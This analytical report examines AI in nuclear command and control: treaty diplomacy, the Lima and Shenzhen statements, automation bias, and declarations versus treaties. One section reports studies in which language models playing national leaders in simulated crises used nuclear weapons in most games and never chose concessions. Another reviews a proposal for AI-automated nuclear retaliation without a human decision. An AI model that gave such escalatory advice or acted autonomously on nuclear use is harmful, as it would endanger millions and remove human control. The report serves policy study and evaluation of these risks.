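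A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seeks consensus on its final document as a whole, so a dispute about one subject can block agreement on all the others. In 2022 Russia blocked the document over passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. A paragraph on human control could therefore fail even if every government at the conference accepted it. Even if the conference had adopted such a paragraph, it would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

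Discussion at the UN continued under the general resolution on military AI, which provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. Mexico's resolution did not provide for any meetings. That made it easier to support, but it also meant that states did not have to discuss nuclear command before the Assembly's next session.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they gave their governments a channel for talks on AI. The Lima statement had come without any follow-up meetings, so the channel filled part of that gap. Officials could use it to ask what the other side means by human control, or to agree on what to do if a program causes an incident. But because the channel covers AI in general, it also has to deal with civilian technology, and officials who understand AI policy seldom know how a launch order is transmitted.

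The channel may still matter less than the next summit, since the Lima statement came out of preparations for a leaders' meeting rather than the AI talks in Geneva six months earlier. A summit gives officials a deadline and both leaders a reason to want something to announce.

Two more opportunities followed in the autumn. Paragraph 4 had put AI in NC3 on the provisional agenda for the Assembly session that opened in September, which allowed governments to submit a new draft but did not oblige them to. In October, P5 officials held their talks in New York without publicising them. They would not have needed Mexico's wording to agree on something, because by the Arms Control Association's count all five governments had already affirmed human control in some form. Russia would probably have been the hardest to persuade, since it had joined none of the earlier pledges, but it had also argued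 that states with nuclear weapons should discuss such matters mainly among themselves. No government has described the talks, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone proposed an agreement.

### Two accounts from Shenzhen

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration does not mention AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then described an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. The table compares the declaration and the understanding with the earlier texts.

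| Text or account | Subject | What it requires of humans | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control | Both governments, in closely matching accounts |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems | Control and oversight | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons |
| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | Nuclear risks | Nothing specific to AI | The American, Chinese and Russian leaders |
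| Bessent's account, 2026 | Military decisions that involve AI | Taking part, and being involved before a major operation begins | Bessent, describing what Trump and Xi had agreed |

Bessent's account has the widest scope because it covers conventional operations, which could matter a great deal for nuclear risk. If an automated system attacked a warning radar during a conventional war, the other side might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The Lima statement would not apply, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon, but a rule that humans must take part in every major operation might prevent the mistake.

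It also requires the least of those humans. An officer who watches a screen while a program selects the targets takes part in the decision without controlling it. Bessent's description also left unclear which operations count as "major". A nuclear launch certainly would, but an automatic cyberattack on a command network might not, although it could do more to start a nuclear war than many large conventional operations.

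At Lima, both governments gave matching accounts, which was good evidence that they had negotiated the sentence. A description by the US Treasury secretary is not enough to show this, because he may have been summarising a carefully agreed text or giving his impression of a conversation. The best confirmation would be a Chinese account in matching words, because Beijing would then have publicly accepted the commitment and could not later dismiss it as an American interpretation. Udinmwen noted a week after the meeting that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

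There is little reason to think Bessent invented it. China had already accepted human control over nuclear decisions at Lima, and a loose statement about human involvement in other military decisions would hardly restrict it. The vagueness is believable, since two leaders can agree in conversation that machines should not start wars and never discuss what that means for a radar system.

It is harder to explain why the three-way declaration left AI out. Before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. If the report was accurate, they either had not finished those discussions by 19 November or had decided to leave the subject to the new dialogue. Russia's dislike of such declarations may have contributed, because the three-way text, unlike an understanding between Trump and Xi,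 needed Putin's agreement.

The omission does not rule out later work on AI. A dialogue on nuclear risks could include it without settling the size of China's arsenal or the future of American missile defence. Ryabkov's scepticism the day after the meeting was about a formal dialogue on arms control, which is more demanding. But the declaration contains no commitment on AI that any of the three governments could hold the others to.

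Leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, are due to meet in the United States in mid-December 2026. The group deals mainly with economic questions, but if Trump and Xi both attend, they could use the summit to publish a common version of what Bessent described.

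## Would the proposed limits forbid anything states intend to do?

If Trump and Xi publish a common text at the G20 summit, and all the nuclear-armed states later turn it into a treaty that bars machines from launching nuclear weapons by themselves, no government is currently known to have a project it would need to cancel. No government has announced a plan to let AI launch its weapons, and there is no public evidence of a secret plan. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

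On this view, the ban would not require governments to change anything. Armed forces are bringing AI into warning and advice, which the ban would not cover. If one program gave a mistaken warning and a president responded by starting a war with a strike from another program's list, every government could still be complying with the treaty. The treaty might even do harm, because governments could cite it as proof that they had dealt with AI in nuclear command, and diplomats would have spent years on the one use that nobody wanted.

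Many supporters of a ban accept part of this. The Arms Control Association calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient". It still wants the major nuclear-armed states to adopt the principle, ideally in a binding agreement.

### Four texts and five systems

The argument is easier to test on particular systems than in general. The five systems below are imaginary, though some resemble real projects, and all use trained software.

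- **Automatic retaliation:** a president switches the system on during a crisis. If it later detects nuclear explosions and cannot reach any leader, it fires without a further human act.
- **Sensor fusion:** a program merges satellite and radar data into one assessment. An officer reads the result and passes it on, but does not see the original data.
- **Strike options:** a language model drafts a short list of possible strikes. Officers present the list, and the president chooses.
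- **Retargeting:** after the president has ordered a strike, software assigns the surviving missiles to new targets. Nobody approves the changes.
- **Torpedo:** a human orders a nuclear-armed torpedo to attack a port. It steers itself there for many hours without contact.

| System | Three-power wording, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
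| Automatic retaliation | Forbidden: no human helps to execute the launch | Unclear: the president decided, but in advance | Forbidden: the system initiates the decision to fire | Forbidden: AI acts autonomously in a major military action |
| Sensor fusion | Unclear: the officer is involved but may not be in control | Allowed: a warning is not a decision to use weapons | Unclear: the Assembly did not define "oversight" | Allowed: a human is involved, and no operation has begun |
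| Strike options | Unclear: officers take part, but the model shapes the choice | Allowed: the president decides | Unclear: the model may not count as part of NC3 | Allowed: a human chooses the operation |
| Retargeting | Forbidden: no human helps to choose what the missiles hit | Unclear: "the decision" may not include the targets | Forbidden: nobody oversees the changes | Unclear: a human began the operation, but AI directs it |
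| Torpedo | Unclear: steering may not count as executing the decision | Allowed: a human decided to use the weapon | Unclear: a weapon's steering may not count as part of NC3 | Unclear: a human began the attack, but AI completes it |

These entries follow from the ordinary meaning of the words. None of the texts is legally binding, so "forbidden" means only that the system would contradict the text. A government that defines control as loosely as Russia does could dispute some entries.

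Bessent's account is especially hard to apply because he described the understanding in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and then that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The torpedo satisfies the second version, since a human launches it, but may violate the first.

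The table largely supports the sceptic. None of the four texts clearly forbids the fusion program or the language model, the two of the five systems closest to what armed forces have said they want. The Lima statement, the only one of the four texts that both the United States and China have published, does not clearly forbid any of the systems. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about distorted decision-making and shorter response times, but only in the preamble, and the demand itself is only for "control and oversight".

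The sceptic is right about the existing texts, but half of the 20 entries are unclear, and governments could settle most of those by defining their terms. If "control" meant that an officer had to see the satellite and radar data separately before passing on a warning, the three-power wording would forbid the fusion program as described here. A ban would then restrict what states plan to do, which may be one reason governments modernising missile warning have not defined the word.

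### Strategists who want an automatic response

Automated retaliation also has advocates. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need a "dead hand" of its own. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) quotes their proposal for "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Lowther and McGiffin reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to an attack, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, they argued, the enemy would have nothing to gain from trying.

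The proposal addresses a real problem, since leaders who trust that retaliation will follow an attack have less reason to launch on a warning of one. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for much the same purpose, though it kept a human in the bunker to make the final launch decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz also review the case against automation. Software fails in ways its designers did not expect. An automated control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Software can also repeat its owners' biases. In the early 1980s a Soviet program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike using selective data that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggression. Its results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Speed is also a danger. In 2010 automated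 trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, and although the market recovered, a nuclear strike could not be undone.

An automatic system would also be a target for hackers. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, players with relevant experience could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A machine that fires when it loses contact with the country's leaders would be particularly dangerous, because an intruder who cut the connection would meet one of its conditions for launch.

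States can also prepare for a leader's death by delegating authority to other people, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did for the launch of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Delegation is dangerous too, since an officer might act without good reason, but an officer can also doubt a report and wait. Lowther and McGiffin's argument supports having a reliable means of retaliation much better than it supports removing the last human from the decision to launch.

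The proposal to automate nuclear use came from two strategists rather than a government, and American policy since 2022 has contradicted it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars want such automation. But the two strategists are intelligent people who reached their conclusion by ordinary strategic reasoning, and a future administration might agree with them.

### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable

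Lowther and McGiffin wanted to automate the launch decision for defence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state might also want to do so for blackmail. Threatening a nuclear-armed opponent is difficult because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and the opponent knows it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that the crash can only be avoided if he swerves himself. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would similarly give up the ability to back down, which could make the threat credible.

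Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said how strongly they would support NATO using the missiles or aircraft.

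Participants then read another version, in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. Some read that people would carry out the order in the usual way. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

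| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One of the two | One of the two, in milder wording | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant effect (39.1% against 38.5%) |
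| Effect on support for crossing Putin's red line | Down | No significant effect | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Effect on the perceived risk of an accident | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant effect (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first experiment, people who read about the automated threat were told outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Of these, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later experiments because a real system might include an override.

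The politicians' answers matter most because they most resemble the people a real threat would target. They were slightly less willing to defy the machine, although they did not think it significantly more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The effect was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the sample was small. In the 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That summary fits the first public sample well, but only the second part fits the politicians.

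The experiment's results also call for caution because answering a questionnaire about Estonia is very different from deciding whether to defend it. The experiment removed the greatest practical difficulty, which is proving that the machine is on and that nobody can switch it off. A real government would have to take its enemy's word for much of this, and would find the threat less frightening if it thought the enemy might still be able to switch the machine off.

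The experiments still weaken the claim that a ban would forbid nothing useful. They also matter for the invented scores used earlier, which assumed that a launch machine offers only reassurance. If it also helped a government intimidate its rivals, being the only government to have one might score 4 instead of 2, and the ban would become a prisoner's dilemma. A ban on a more useful machine would therefore achieve more but be harder to keep.

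A government that wanted to use an automated nuclear system for blackmail would have to announce it, and under a treaty banning such systems, it would be admitting a violation. A ban would therefore be easier to monitor for systems meant to coerce than for those meant only to retaliate.

### Banning something before anyone wants it

A limit can be easier to agree on when it forbids nothing that states intend to do. A government that had already built a prohibited system and found it useful would be far harder to negotiate with than one that had never thought of building it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which no state had done at the time. Nearly six decades later, Schwartz and Horowitz list a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the systems Russia is developing. If Russia put it into orbit, it would break a rule that Moscow accepted when it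 had little to give up.

The same treaty shows the limits of early bans. It has not stopped the Russian programme, although it gives other governments legal grounds to object. The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile designed to enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit, and the United States accepted that this did not violate the treaty. A government could use a similar gap in the Lima statement to defend automatic retaliation.

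No government has made the formal commitment that Perry World House finds missing, which is further evidence against the view that a ban would require states to give up nothing. Governments may want to keep their options open. They may also worry that a treaty on AI in launch decisions could lead to demands for limits on AI in early warning, or they may think a ban would achieve too little to justify the trouble of negotiating it. Only the first reason suggests that a state might one day want to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and the public record does not show how much that reason influences governments.

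The timing argument is good for automatic launch, because there are still no known systems to dismantle. It is much weaker for warning and advice, because governments already want those uses and are funding them.

### Whether the human in the loop decides

The sceptic also claims that a human who receives advice from a machine may have little real choice. Researchers have studied this as automation bias. They distinguish it from algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

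*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The result is now partly out of date, because the public has had more than three further years of experience with language models, so knowing a little about AI no longer means what it did in 2023.

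Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged more accurately when to trust the algorithm.

This is encouraging, since cadets become officers and their training includes work with AI. But the two groups answered roughly two or more years apart, so some of the difference could come from changes in AI and in how familiar people were with it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Identifying an aircraft in a survey also doesn't cause the kind of stress that a missile warning would.

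Earlier research suggests the problem is worse for missile warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers would have excellent reason to trust a warning program that had been right every day for ten years, and they would be badly prepared for the day it was wrong. A better program could therefore produce fewer false alarms but make each remaining one harder to stop.

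People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A human in the loop can therefore make matters worse, which is another reason it matters what the human knows and how much time they have to check.

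These studies suggest that human involvement can affect the outcome but does not guarantee a sound decision. Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on any particular model, and the cadets' results are consistent with this. Either a well-trained officer with separate sources of evidence or an exhausted one with a single screen would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to be present.

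### Language models in simulated crises

If a language model drafted the options, what it tends to recommend would also matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and did not have to match their announcements.

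At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The result is still worrying for nuclear command, because leaders responding to a missile warning always face a deadline.

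Payne's figures are weaker evidence of what a model would advise a real president. Under the game's rules, the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Escalating was therefore often the sensible way to win. There were no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. Developers have since released newer models.

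Jensen and colleagues used a very different design and got much calmer answers. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. They and the company Scale AI varied the country and the wording and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

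Much of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1-0.98^{31}\approx 47\%$$

The rest must have other causes, most obviously the rules that rewarded escalation and the way each side's moves provoked the other. A low rate for single answers is therefore not very reassuring if a government consults a model repeatedly during a crisis.

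Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression when models give advice. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A president who received one such answer could not tell that asking the same question again might have produced a different recommendation. But the most consistent of the eight models, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

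The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with about 10% when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an American officer might also use such a model to predict what North Korea would do, and would then be relying on the model's assumptions about North Korea.

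Jensen and colleagues list serious limitations of their study. They had no answers from human experts to compare with the models', and all the questions were in English. The models could not ask for more information or propose a private message to the other side. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "none of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Neither study tested a system that any government uses, and neither shows that a model's advice would change a leader's mind.

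The two studies do support the sceptic's view of where the danger lies. A president who picked from a list of options drafted by one of these models would satisfy the Lima statement, even if the list was erratic. To address this, a limit would have to specify how officers use the model, such as by requiring them to ask it several times and report any differences between its answers, or to draft their own options before seeing its list. Outsiders could not check whether officers complied, but a government would have good reason to adopt such rules even if its rivals did not, because bad advice mainly harms the leader who takes it.

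## Can declarations do the work of a treaty?

Rules on how officers use a language model don't need a treaty, and some analysts think human control over nuclear launch doesn't either. They argue that if every government wants human control anyway, each can commit to it in a declaration. Others think a declaration is too weak because the next president can drop it without notice.

### Who wants a treaty

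The most prominent recent call for a treaty is the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It came from a July 2026 meeting at the papal summer residence, attended by Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, puts the number of participants at more than 200. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It does not define "reckless", so any government could sign such a treaty and call its own integration careful. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says the document will matter only if governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards.

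The Arms Control Association also wants binding rules, though it is more flexible than the Rome text. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech at the assembly, the association's director, Kimball (2026), calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. But he would accept a commitment to human control made "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement". The association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* is firmer, treating national assurances as helpful but insufficient without binding legal measures.

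MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, take nearly the opposite view. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they argue that American and Chinese officials should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms" in their talks on AI. Their paper covers AI risks in general, but it offers the Lima statement as a model. In their reading, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

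Most other proposals from 2026 fall between these positions. In September, the American scholar Melanie Sisson and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang set out possible rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that on its own decides on nuclear use or attacks nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

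Just before the Shenzhen meeting, NTI asked the United States, Russia and China for commitments to human control and senior-level talks on AI and nuclear risk. It also asked each country for regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways they could fail or fall under someone else's control. It advised readers to keep their expectations modest.

### What declarations offer

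Supporters usually argue first that declarations can be made quickly, but some take much longer than others. In 1991 Moscow answered an American nuclear initiative in eight days, whereas the single sentence agreed at Lima came after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy". American and Russian negotiators took about a year to produce all of New START, including its inspection rules, though they could build on an earlier treaty. Distrust slowed the Lima talks far more than legal drafting did.

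Declarations also let governments avoid the problem of verification. A senator asked to approve a treaty on nuclear command would want to know how the United States would detect Russian or Chinese cheating, and an honest official would have to admit that it probably could not. Nobody expects inspections to back up a summit communiqué, so leaders can issue one without opening any secret system to inspectors.

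Declarations are easier to revise than treaties when technology changes, but this advantage matters mainly for limits on AI in warning and advice. A treaty that defined AI in 2018 might well have overlooked language models that draft military options. However, a rule that only a human may order a launch would not need revision when the software changed.

Declarations can also lead to binding law. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each said they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and the UN General Assembly welcomed this in a resolution that called on all states to refrain from doing so. Four years later the rule became part of the Outer Space Treaty. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) suggests that the Lima statement has some of this potential, describing it as an important signal to other countries even though it has no legal force.

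### What they lack

Leaders can abandon treaties as well as declarations, although critics point out that they can abandon a declaration overnight. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the ABM and INF treaties as agreements that collapsed when technology or politics changed, and notes that even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators. The United States left the ABM Treaty after six months' notice. Unlike a declaration, a treaty with a notice period gives other governments time to object or prepare.

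Vague wording is a more serious weakness, though the Rome text shows that people who want a treaty can be vague as well. Treaty negotiators at least have to argue over definitions before they sign, whereas each side can endorse a declaration with its own interpretation of the text. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) observes that governments have centred their efforts on keeping a human in the loop. A widely repeated phrase like this can make governments seem to agree on more than they do.

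A treaty would also allow the other parties to suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. This threat helps deter cheating on warhead limits because each side fears a larger enemy arsenal. It would do much less to protect a ban on automatic launch. If Russia switched on a machine that could launch by itself, the United States would be free to build one too, but few American officers would want to.

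Declarations and treaties both suffer when important states don't join. A treaty can reassure hesitant governments by taking effect only once certain states have ratified it, but this lets any one of those states hold it up. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Four earlier promises

The largest experiment with nuclear declarations began on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and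 Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

These presidential nuclear initiatives removed thousands of weapons that no treaty had covered. The United States finished its withdrawals by mid-1992, and by then Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons left in other republics. Governments could see some of this happening, especially where weapons left a foreign country, but neither side could inspect the other's stores. Since 2004 American officials have complained that Russia did not do everything it promised. The initiatives succeeded mostly because each government had its own reason to act. The United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and Soviet leaders feared losing track of warheads as their country broke up.

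The detargeting pledges of 1994 resemble a limit on software much more closely. That January, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. The United States gave its land-based missiles targets in the open ocean. A target is only data in a computer, so neither side could check what the other had done, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes at most. The pledge could still have mattered if an American missile had been launched by accident, because it would have fallen into the sea.

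In January 2022, all five NPT nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed that they did not target one another. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Nobody outside the missile forces can tell whether the promise still holds, or whether it ever fully did. This is a discouraging precedent for the Lima statement, because it shows that a pledge can last for decades without giving anyone a reason to feel safer.

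The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests is easier to monitor. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Dozens of countries later made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by a large majority. Russia and China voted against it.

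Radars would detect the debris from a new test almost at once, so a government could not secretly break this promise. In the three years after the American announcement, no country carried out such a test. The moratorium may not be the only reason, since these tests are rare and the debris threatens the tester's own satellites. It also leaves governments free to own the missiles and use them in a war.

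The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, is the only legally binding promise of the four. Its parties agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, built up a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people while the treaty was coming into force. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Other parties could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

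Proof of the Soviet programme came from people instead of inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the US military destroyed its stocks. As far as anyone knows, the United States kept this unilateral promise during the years when Moscow was violating a binding treaty.

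### Which promises lasted

The table compares the four promises and the Lima statement on five points that seem to have helped commitments last. The judgments are approximate.

| Promise | Specific act | Visible breach | Reciprocity | Roots in domestic rules | Survived a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Yes | Partly | Yes, within days | Strong in the US, where the forces gave up the weapons | Largely in the US, doubtful in Russia |
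| Detargeting, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | Settings and procedures that crews can change | In words |
| Anti-satellite moratorium, 2022 | Yes | Yes | From dozens of states, but not Russia or China | Mainly national policy | Too early to judge |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly, since it allows defensive research | No | On paper | Strong in the US, absent in the Soviet programme | Several Soviet leaders broke it |
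| Lima statement, 2024 | Partly | No | Yes | Strong in the US, unknown in China | In substance in the US, untested in China |

Legal form does not explain the pattern, because the biological weapons treaty was binding and suffered the worst breach. But four cases chosen for their variety prove little about treaties in general. A fairer comparison would include New START, a binding treaty that allowed inspections and gave both governments detailed knowledge of each other's forces for about a decade. The biological weapons treaty did badly because nobody could check compliance, and a treaty on nuclear command would have the same problem.

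The treaty still made a difference after the Soviet programme came to light. It allowed American and British officials to confront Gorbachev with a violation, where otherwise the programme would have been repugnant but largely legal. It also gave Yeltsin a standard he could promise to return to. A binding ban on automatic launch could be useful in the same way if an engineer defected from a secret programme.

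Promises last longest when keeping them requires little sacrifice. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear ones, and Bush gave up weapons his generals could spare. By contrast, Barack Obama and Xi made a political promise in 2015 that neither government would steal commercial secrets through hacking to benefit its companies. Stealing remained profitable and hard to prove, and American officials later accused China of resuming it. CNAS cites China's poor record on that deal as a reason to be vigilant about promises on military AI, though it still favours making them.

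### How Lima has fared under Trump

By these standards, the Lima statement is strongest on reciprocity, because both governments published nearly the same sentence and neither has disowned it. The statement is weakest on visibility, for reasons that apply to every limit on software in nuclear command.

It also survived Trump's return to office. According to the Arms Control Association, his administration told the NPT review conference in May 2026 that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both when officers inform the president's nuclear decisions and when they carry them out. This is broader than the Lima wording and almost the same as the Pentagon's promise under Biden. Trump has dropped many of Biden's policies, so his decision to keep this one suggests that it has support in the armed forces and not only among Democrats.

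But the May statement was about American policy, not the joint promise with China. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth. CNAS reported in May 2026 that no follow-up talks had taken place and urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts work out what that would mean in practice.

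The two governments have since talked more, but less precisely. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese account of Xi's September visit to Washington. The passages it quotes from the American account cover a dialogue on AI, due to continue by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent's description of the November understanding in Shenzhen was no more precise.

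Lonergan sees these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and points out that they have no means of enforcement or verification. It is reasonable to judge the incident channel by whether it helps prevent misunderstandings. An officer could use it to report that a program had malfunctioned before the other side mistook the malfunction for an attack.

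A hotline would help only if the other side answered. The China specialist Carla Freeman, whom AsiaOne cites, recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks Chinese officers cannot speak until their leaders have decided on a response. That may take days, whereas a president reacting to a missile warning has minutes.

MacCarthy and Schonander's reading of the Lima statement explains why it is durable and why its effect is limited. If each government would keep humans in control regardless of what the other did, neither has much reason to break the promise, and a violation by one need not tempt the other to follow, but the statement also changed little. It would matter most if one government feared that the other was building an automatic system and might build its own in response. A government with that fear would want better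 evidence than a sentence in a summit readout.

### Why popular treaties fail in the Senate

A treaty also needs two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can always defeat it. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls found that about four in five Americans supported it. Few voters choose a senator because of an arms control treaty, so opposing one seldom hurts a senator at an election.

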